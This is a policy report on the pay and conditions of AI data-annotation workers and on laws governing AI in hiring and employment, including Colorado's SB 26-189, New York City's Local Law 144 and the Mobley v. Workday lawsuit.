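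The chain can also cross several borders. According to WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli described a US company that hired a Chinese platform to recruit workers, and the Chinese platform passed the job to a Japanese one.

Silva used public sources to identify at least 30 companies that do data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher, because the tech companies rarely disclose their suppliers.

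### Pay and hours in the United States

Two surveys from 2025 give very different pictures of US data workers. The union and TechEquity surveyed people from 28 vendors. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) covers only people who work through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, which paid for the study and helped prepare the questions.

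| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Oxford Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April to July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 160 | 914 |
| How researchers found them | Social media and worker networks | Email to randomly chosen Outlier workers |
| Weekly hours | Median of 29 paid hours | More than half worked under 20 hours |
| Other work | 55% had at least one other job | 50% had another job or their own business, and 25% did other freelance work |

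Workers in the union's survey earned a median of $15 an hour. At 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year, below the $35,000 threshold used in Fabre's figures on low-wage work. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

The hourly figure also leaves out unpaid time. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it. Someone who earns the median and also waits eight unpaid hours makes $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. More than half were not paid for time spent on qualifying tests.

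Workers can also lose access to work. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work after an automated notice about a rule violation, and regained access only because a manager intervened. The worker never found out what had triggered the notice.

Oxford Economics presents data work mainly as a flexible supplement to other income. Of its respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 91% said flexibility had attracted them. But 87% used the money for rising or recurring living costs, and most respondents whose only other work was freelance were looking for a regular job.

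Neither sample represents all US data workers. People who answer a union's survey may have more complaints than other workers. Oxford Economics drew its sample at random, but from one platform, and people who had left or lost access may have had little chance to take part. In both surveys, workers valued working from home at hours they chose. Scale AI reports that two in ten of the Outlier respondents had a disability, compared with 34% in the union's survey.

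Lawyers for data workers dispute that such flexibility makes someone self-employed. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports that a class action accuses Surge AI, a competitor of Scale AI, of deliberately misclassifying annotators as independent contractors and requiring "off-the-clock" training. The law firm behind the suit made similar allegations about Scale AI in 2024. Contractors have no legal right to the minimum wage or overtime pay, so the classification saves a company money.

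### Data workers in other countries

Researchers surveyed about 680 people in Egypt who do data work through online platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that respondents averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, but three in four depended on this work to earn enough to pay their bills. About three-quarters were under 35, and 60% had a bachelor's or technical degree.

Conditions at African outsourcing firms look worse. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) draws on questionnaires from 63 workers. Among those who had worked for the outsourcing firm Sama, 85.4% reported low pay and 83.3% emotional stress. For its competitor Majorel Kenya, both figures were 72.7%. One content moderator described nine-hour days, sudden schedule changes and breaks of no more than five minutes.

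Two-thirds of those 63 workers also complained of strict confidentiality agreements, which help explain why researchers so often rely on labor groups to find respondents. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers through a messaging channel that a workers' collective had organized. Surveys like this can document abuses but can't show how common they are across the industry.

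The best-known accounts of Kenyan data work describe past conditions. National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* connects the encyclical to a *60 Minutes* report on workers who often earned between $1.50 and $2 an hour. Some contractors paid these wages to people who trained earlier AI systems, and current wages may differ.

More recent evidence suggests that working conditions still depend on location. Silva reports that Fairwork, a research project that scores digital platforms on how they treat workers, found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries than in richer ones, even for people doing the same tasks for the same client. Employers can also exploit a worker's legal status. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes firms in Kenya that recruit refugees and people from slums, and describes migrants in Germany whose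 contracts are tied to their residence permits.

### Disturbing material

The harshest conditions are in work with violent or sexual content. In the US survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. A worker at the vendor Telus described seeing people die and cats being tortured, and said opting out might mean having no tasks.

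Consent means little if a worker would lose the job for refusing. People who can't afford a gap in their income face the most pressure and are also the least able to pay for treatment afterward. Of the workers surveyed, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, 22% had access to online therapy and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. The survey did not compare them with people in other jobs, so it can't show how much illness the content caused.

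*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, describes teams at some AI companies that have revised annotators' pay, provided mental health resources and improved communication between engineers and annotators.

### Specialists, AI raters and lost contracts

Since those surveys, AI companies have spent heavily on experts. A computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor, a start-up that sells this kind of data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor.

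Advertised rates are far above the $15 in the union's survey. In early December 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates on the job board AITraining.jobs was $50 an hour, according to its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows typical rates from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. But the median advertised rate is not what the median worker earns, because one advertisement may be for a single surgeon and another for 500 general raters. Advertisements also can't show how many hours of work people get.

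凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese report, describes how a worker under the pseudonym Katya learned how uncertain the hours in this work are. She had lost her work in content marketing to AI. An advertisement offering copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's page, but she closed it because it looked suspicious. Some weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply to Mercor. This time she applied, and an AI interviewed her. Mercor put her on a project with several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her which company's AI she was training.

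The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it had been canceled. Katya had been counting on the pay for an apartment deposit. She accepted Mercor's next offer, which came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Many of these recruits come from the groups Fabre worries about. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. According to Futurism, one PhD graduate was living on food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour job at Mercor.

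AI is also taking over some of the rating. Once an expert has written the criteria, a model can use them to grade thousands of answers. A trainer in Texas told the union's researchers that some tasks had been "literally about rating AI tasks". Another rater, Andrew Lauzon, said managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know a fact, so the AI was in effect helping to check itself. In the survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, but there is no good count of the rating jobs AI has eliminated.

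People have already lost work because of clients' decisions. Google announced in 2024 that it would end its contract with the vendor Appen, a year after US raters on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency. The contract provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Silva could not determine how many independent contractors lost work.

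In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google and other clients then stopped working with Scale AI. A month after Meta's announcement, Scale AI said it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

### Does Fabre's description still fit?

Nobody knows what the typical data worker earns, because nobody has reliably counted the workforce. The union and TechEquity think companies building the main AI models rely on tens of thousands of people worldwide. Oxford Economics, using a broader definition and Scale AI's data, estimates that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a chance to earn money in 2024, but provided only about 9,000 full-time jobs.

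"Hidden" is the best-supported part of Fabre's claim. It applies to Katya as well as to a moderator in Nairobi, because secrecy about clients affects workers at every pay level. "Low-wage" fits general raters in the US survey and many workers abroad, but not a doctor earning $200 an hour. Other workers fall in between, with good hourly pay but too few hours. Someone who works ten hours a week at $50 an hour makes $26,000 a year.

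Fabre would have described the workforce better by adding that the work is often insecure for both general raters and specialists. This insecurity is less likely than low pay to disappear as AI companies hire more experts.

### Remedies and the companies' replies

Walk Free notes that Leo XIV asks for transparency in the technology supply chain so that no company gains an advantage from "hidden exploitation". SOMO wants AI companies to name their data vendors and describe the working conditions. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they had used for their models. With disclosure, workers, journalists and regulators would know whom to hold responsible, though it wouldn't raise anyone's pay by itself.

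TechEquity has written a standard for contractors in the US technology industry, and an alliance of content moderators' unions has published eight protocols for safe moderation. The union's study found that no major technology company had put these recommendations into practice. Fairwork had scored four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, and all four received less than 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage.

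The companies dispute parts of this account. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates to ensure all contributors earn at least the local minimum wage, and that people on sensitive projects can use wellness services. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said its own safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimums. Whether either pay claim holds depends on which hours are counted, because a worker can earn the minimum wage for each completed task and still fall below it once waiting and training time are included.

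Amazon pointed to its Supply Chain Standards, which it says require all suppliers to keep workplaces safe and treat workers with dignity. But Amazon also recommends data vendors to its cloud customers, and it says in promotional material that it screens these vendors for security and confidentiality agreements. Silva found no sign that it checks their labor conditions. Microsoft has gone further in one respect. A human rights assessment that it commissioned or conducted identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks in its AI supply chain.

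Even a well-meaning buyer may struggle to set a fair rate. Tattle, an organization that builds online-safety datasets, paid contributors by the task to label about 8,000 tweets for abusive language. Its later contributors included academics, social workers and journalists with very different incomes and costs of living. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how hard it was to decide what to pay each of them. A living wage is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't determine how much more an expert should earn.

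The union and TechEquity also want technology companies to share legal liability with their subcontractors as joint employers. This would give legal force to John Paul II's idea of the indirect employer. A rater whose staffing firm withheld pay could make a legal claim against Google as well, and Google would have a reason to check the firm before hiring it.

Direct employment would go further by removing the intermediaries and making responsibility clear. But a company might then hire fewer people. It might also insist on fixed shifts, though employee status doesn't require them, and that would hurt workers who need to stop when they are ill or a child wakes up. In the US survey, 45% of respondents were already part-time employees, and many of the people interviewed set their own schedules.

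## Worker participation, transparency and accountability

Fabre asks for worker participation, transparency and accountability in a single phrase and does not explain how any of them would work. In the United States, participation depends mainly on unions, and few young or low-wage workers belong to one. Transparency and accountability increasingly come from state and city laws, but these focus on hiring and do much less about the software that schedules and monitors employees. Employers have also complied poorly with New York City's law, the oldest of these.

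### How workers could take part

Suppose a hotel chain plans to buy software that decides the order in which housekeepers clean rooms. The housekeepers could have a say in several ways:

- With advance notice, they learn what the chain is buying and when it will arrive. They can prepare, but they can't change the plan.
- With consultation, managers ask for their views before buying. A housekeeper might point out that the software ignores the time it takes to push a cart between floors. Management still decides.
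- With collective bargaining, their union negotiates terms that go into a contract. If the chain breaks them, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator.
- With board seats, workers elect some of the company's directors, who vote on large investments but would rarely discuss the order of rooms.

US employers have no general duty to consult workers about new technology. If the workers have a union, the employer must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and this generally includes how technology affects them. Employers and unions often dispute whether the employer must also bargain over the decision to buy the technology.

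German law gives workers more influence. Workers can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, and the council represents all of them, including those who don't belong to a union. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. Since 2021, the council has also been entitled to outside expert help when it assesses AI. American employers could not simply copy this model, because federal labor law forbids them from dominating or supporting an organization that deals with them on workers' behalf.

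### Contracts in hotels and ports

The Culinary Workers Union represents housekeepers, cooks and servers in Las Vegas. Its 2023 contracts with the big casino companies require advance notice of technology that affects jobs, and training for workers whose jobs change. They also give workers some protection against tracking devices. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service.

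The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment and requires port employers to follow an agreed process before they bring in partly automated machines.

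The casino contracts allow automation but make employers cover part of what it costs workers, while the port contract limits the automation itself. Dockworkers could hold out for such limits because a strike closes ports that importers can't easily avoid. Restaurant workers have much less leverage, since customers can eat somewhere else. The casino contracts are therefore a more realistic model for most unionized low-wage workers.

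### Do consulted workers fare better?

In 2022 the OECD surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions.

This result fits Fabre's request, but it doesn't show that consultation caused the improvement. Employers who consult their staff may treat them better in other ways, and people who feel heard may judge the same software more favorably. The survey also left out restaurants, shops and warehouses. Researchers could test this better by introducing the same software with consultation at some sites and without it at others, then comparing pay, injuries and resignations.

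Economists have stronger evidence on board seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform. The reform exempted new companies of a certain type from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but older ones still had to. The researchers found no clear effect on wages, but the companies with worker directors invested more in machinery and other capital. Worker directors therefore don't seem to deter investment, but they are unlikely to raise pay.

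### Whom bargaining leaves out

About 10% of US wage and salary workers belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share is a little over 4% among workers aged 16 to 24 and below 2% in restaurants and bars. Federal labor law gives independent contractors, including many delivery drivers and data workers, no right to bargain collectively. In his 2025 statement, Gudziak also recommended worker centers, which advise and organize workers who have no union, but employers have no duty to bargain with these centers.

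Better union contracts would therefore not cover most of the people Fabre is concerned about. A 19-year-old kitchen worker would gain more from a legal right to notice and consultation that did not depend on union membership. Job applicants need legal rights too, because a union contract rarely helps people the employer hasn't hired.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose Elena, who is 56, applies in early 2027 for a receptionist's job at a Denver hotel. Software scores each résumé by comparing it with the job advertisement. It misreads a date on Elena's résumé, records a six-year gap in her employment and gives her a low score. The recruiter looks only at the 20 highest-scoring applicants.

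Without specific rights, Elena gets a short rejection email or hears nothing. She doesn't know that software scored her, so she has no reason to look for a mistake. She might suspect age discrimination, which is illegal however an employer makes its decisions, but she has no evidence. Another hotel's software may misread the same line the next week.

Colorado legislators have given applicants like her several new rights in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The hotel and Elena would go through these steps:

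1. Before using the software, the hotel must tell applicants about it clearly. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting Elena, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how to ask for more information, including the name of the software, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
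3. Elena can ask how to obtain her data and correct factual errors. She can correct the date, but the act does not let her demand a correction of the score itself.
4. She can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

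These rights could solve Elena's problem if the hotel answers quickly. But the hotel has 30 days to send the explanation, and the act does not require it to hold the job open while she appeals. It may have hired another receptionist by the time a reviewer notices the mistake. The correction would still help if she applied there again.

Elena may also learn that software ranked her, but not why. The reviewer must have access to the main factors behind the score, but the act does not expressly give Elena the same information. The hotel can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The attorney general's rules could require fuller explanations, which would bring the law closer to Leo XIV's request for decisions that people can understand and contest.

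If Elena's age lowered her score, correcting the date won't help much. She would need to show discrimination, which usually takes data on many applicants.

### What Colorado's law leaves out

The Colorado act replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems but never took effect. The new act focuses on notices, documentation and individual rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

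The act covers software that materially influences a decision about employment or pay, even if a person makes the final choice. But it excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, such as "routine scheduling" and "workflow management." A housekeeper therefore probably has no right to an explanation when software changes the order in which rooms are cleaned. The argument that the act applies is stronger if a new schedule cuts the housekeeper's hours, because the exclusion does not cover decisions that materially influence pay.

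The act's employment provisions cover work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. Delivery drivers and AI raters who work as independent contractors may therefore get no protection when an app suspends them. This makes the act weakest for some of the workers who are least able to challenge software by other means.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, explanation and review requirements. Elena can't sue the hotel for failing to send an explanation, though she keeps her existing right to sue for discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time position. That is very little for a state law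 covering hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care.

The law's start date has also been in some doubt. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the older act in court in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended as a result. But on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the new act's compliance date in *A view from DC*.

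### Rules in other states

The main US rules differ in what they give workers and applicants. The table shows how they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | What it gives workers or applicants | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Notice and a published yearly bias audit | No right to an explanation or appeal | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
| California civil rights rules | Discrimination law applies to automated tools, and employers keep records for four years | No general duty to audit | In force since October 2025 |
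| Illinois HB 3773 | Notice, and a ban on AI use that has a discriminatory effect | No required audit | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers can't use AI as a defense against discrimination claims | Workers still have to prove discrimination | In force since October 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | Cover only tools that replace human decisions, with an exception for some hiring tools | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
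| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, data correction and human review | Only the attorney general can enforce these rights | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |

The website AI Law Tracker lists the Illinois law as in effect. The law amends the state's Human Rights Act and covers decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, so it protects current employees as well as applicants. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic.

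Under California's privacy rules, a business that plans to use an automated system must first explain how the system works, what its output is for and what happens to people who opt out. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision.

But the rules may help few low-wage applicants. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and apply only when software makes a decision without human involvement. A recruiter counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. Employers also do not have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

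California legislators tried to go further with Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to give notice of automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected that it would require even businesses using harmless tools to give notice, and he preferred to let the privacy rules take effect first. Those rules leave out many decisions in which a manager plays some part, so they only partly substitute for a law on discipline and dismissal.

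### What happened in New York City

New York City has the longest experience with this kind of law. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties reach $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

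The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the same comparison of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The audits also measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. An audit would not detect that a tool gives low scores to people over 50 or to applicants with disabilities, and it would not show whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

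Researchers also struggled to find audits. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website, recorded what they found and asked the employers to correct mistakes. Of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

Those figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because recruiters still exercised judgment. When employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, an outsider can't tell whether the absence of an audit is legal. The title of *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

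Most of the published audits reported results within the four-fifths rule of thumb. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because employers have a strong reason not to publish bad results, which rejected applicants could use in court.

The city's enforcement was also weak. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

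Complaints were an equally poor way to find violations. The city correctly directed only three of the 12 test calls made by the comptroller's staff. Even with a better telephone service, few applicants would complain, because those who never received a notice usually do not know that software was involved. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

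Enforcement may now be getting tougher. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated employment tools before the department contacts them. At a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, Levine appeared alongside union leaders and former AI company employees. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, his strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

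The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) goes beyond hiring and orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could give the council better evidence on scheduling and monitoring, which Local Law 144 does not cover.

Fabre's request for transparency needs an enforcement plan as well as a disclosure rule. Every large employer could be required to list its AI tools in a public register or sign a statement that it uses none, which would make failures to disclose easier to investigate. The department could then check a random sample instead of waiting for complaints.

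### When the human reviewer agrees with the software

Human reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes like the one on Elena's résumé, but they often trust the software too much. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates, some with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People with no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, chose white and nonwhite candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time.

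The participants were volunteers in an online experiment, and professional recruiters may be more careful. But recruiters also have less time for each application and may have to justify disagreeing with an expensive tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally could not do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies could make faulty algorithms look legitimate.

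This is a particular problem for California's privacy rules because an employer can avoid them by putting a qualified person in the process. Colorado addresses it more directly by defining meaningful review and excluding reviewers who default to the software's output. An investigator would still find it hard to tell, in a single case, whether a reviewer agreed with the software or deferred to it.

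To show whether reviewers use their own judgment, employers could have them assess each application before seeing the score, and record how often they change a decision. If a hotel's reviewers upheld every one of 500 rejections, the attorney general would have good reason to ask how long they spent on each. A high reversal rate would suggest that the tool itself needs fixing.

### Who is liable

Employers usually buy hiring software from another company, so the employer and the vendor can each blame the other for a discriminatory result. The most important US case on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him.

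In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. If that argument succeeds, vendors could be directly liable under federal discrimination law. Such liability would fit John Paul II's idea of the indirect employer. In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

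The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. In September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that lawyers for the applicants also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

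Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

- Employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and each one chooses which features to switch on.
- There is no evidence that the software scored or screened the great majority of the people who joined the age collective.
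- The applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data that the lawyers obtained did not include it.
- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument has some force, since employers often reject people without using AI. But it also shows how little applicants can learn from the outside.

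Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, applicants will have to bring separate lawsuits, and few people seeking low-wage jobs could afford one. Hiring an expert to analyze hiring software may cost more than an applicant could win for missing out on a receptionist job.

Notice and record-keeping would make such cases easier to judge. Colorado's act requires employers to tell rejected applicants if software materially influenced the decision, and to keep the necessary records for at least three years. Those records could help an applicant with a good claim, or show that an employer never used a disputed feature.

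In a discrimination case under Colorado law, a court also divides fault between the software vendor and the employer according to what each did. If the hotel were 70% responsible for a $50,000 loss and the vendor 30%, the hotel's share would be $35,000 and the vendor's $15,000. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself.

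Under the Colorado act, using AI does not excuse discrimination. Mills describes Connecticut's similar provision as the strictest rule on employer liability in any state. But neither provision gives workers the evidence they need to prove discrimination.

### Federal pressure on state laws

In 2025, some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws the department considers too burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and called for proposals for a national law.

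An executive order can't override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can make legislators more cautious. The order criticized Colorado's original AI Act by name, and five months later Colorado replaced that act with the narrower one. Federal pressure was not the only reason, since businesses in the state had also been fighting the original law for two years.

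The federal government is also doing less about the kind of discrimination that hiring software is most likely to cause. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact (also called adverse impact). Federal law still prohibits such discrimination in employment and workers can sue over it. With less federal enforcement, state enforcement and private lawsuits such as *Mobley* have become more important.

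A single national law could serve workers well if it extended the strongest state protections to workers in every state. Blocking state laws without replacing them would leave applicants like Elena with ordinary discrimination law and no right to know that software had scored them.

### Employers' objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the employers' case when Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on October 26, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the state had published no estimate of the cost of compliance and that businesses would receive the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. He asked for at least 12 months after publication, a grace period, or staged deadlines.

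Some of the costs should be small, since an employer can give the first notice with a link and use a standard format for explanations. Human review costs more. If a hotel rejects 400 applicants for one job and 40 of them ask for a review, the reviews will take ten hours at 15 minutes each. A large chain could manage that, but a family-run inn might not. Colorado's act has no exemption for small organizations, though it requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable.

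The complaint about timing is fair. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Phasing in the more expensive duties for small employers would be a reasonable compromise. Large employers have less excuse, since Colorado first passed a law on the subject in 2024.

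Employers also consider the rules vague. Under the act, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking candidates. Crenshaw wants the attorney general to narrow a draft presumption about when this happens, because he thinks it goes beyond the act. But a presumption can also make it clearer to employers when they have to comply. Examples would help both sides. One could compare a recruiter who reads every application and glances at a score with a recruiter who reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores.

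The conflict between state rules is a more serious problem. If a trained recruiter in each state reviews a software ranking and the applications before deciding, Colorado's act may apply because the ranking influenced the choice, but California's privacy rules would not because a person was sufficiently involved. An employer in both states needs different notices and procedures for the same tool. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also warned that Colorado's rules could conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

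National employers can reduce the burden by giving all applicants the strongest form of each protection, although they would still need separate legal notices. States could help by agreeing on common definitions and a standard notice. Neither step would require weakening applicants' rights.

At the same hearing, EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging Colorado to strengthen its rules, the opposite of what the Chamber wanted. New York's experience supports the groups on enforcement, though it gives less support for more paperwork. Most violations will go undetected if employers decide whether a law applies to them and enforcement depends on applicants' complaints. An applicant like Elena would benefit most from a prompt explanation and a reviewer who can offer an interview before the hotel fills the job.

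## Protecting jobs, retraining workers and sharing the gains

Fabre also asks for good jobs to be protected, for retraining where needed and for correction of the power imbalances that technology makes worse. For young and low-wage workers, the best-tested help is training for a particular industry, run with employers who have jobs to fill. Layoff notice helps people who already have jobs, but neither it nor wage insurance helps those whom firms never hire. Shared ownership and taxes on AI could reach more people, though most of these measures are still proposals.

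### Notice before a layoff

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which covers employers with 100 or more employees, delays layoffs but does not prevent them. Covered employers must give 60 days' notice of layoffs affecting at least 50 workers at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). An employer that breaks the rule can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay.

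Longer notice before a layoff helps workers. In *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues studied Swedish workers who became entitled to longer notice at a certain age. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next jobs, probably because they could search while still employed.

But many low-wage workers never get this notice. A restaurant with 30 employees is too small for the federal law, and part-time staff do not count toward its thresholds. California's law covers sites with 75 or more employees, but it only counts people who have worked there for at least six of the previous 12 months as employees, so a young worker hired in March and laid off in June would have no right to notice under it.

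### Asking employers whether AI was the cause

New York was the first state to ask about AI in layoff notices. Since March 2025, its form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers who check it must name the technology. In the first year, none of the more than 160 companies that filed notices cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

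AI may have caused no large layoffs in New York that year, but the form is also a weak test of whether it did. The state added the question without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it or how large a part AI must play. Lawyers differ on whether an answer is required. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, while National Law Review's article says employers may wonder if it is optional.

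Companies have reasons to explain layoffs differently to investors than to the state. A Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers found that 59% emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. A company can exaggerate AI's role in an earnings call and leave it out of a state form, where mentioning it might bring bad publicity or a dispute with a union.

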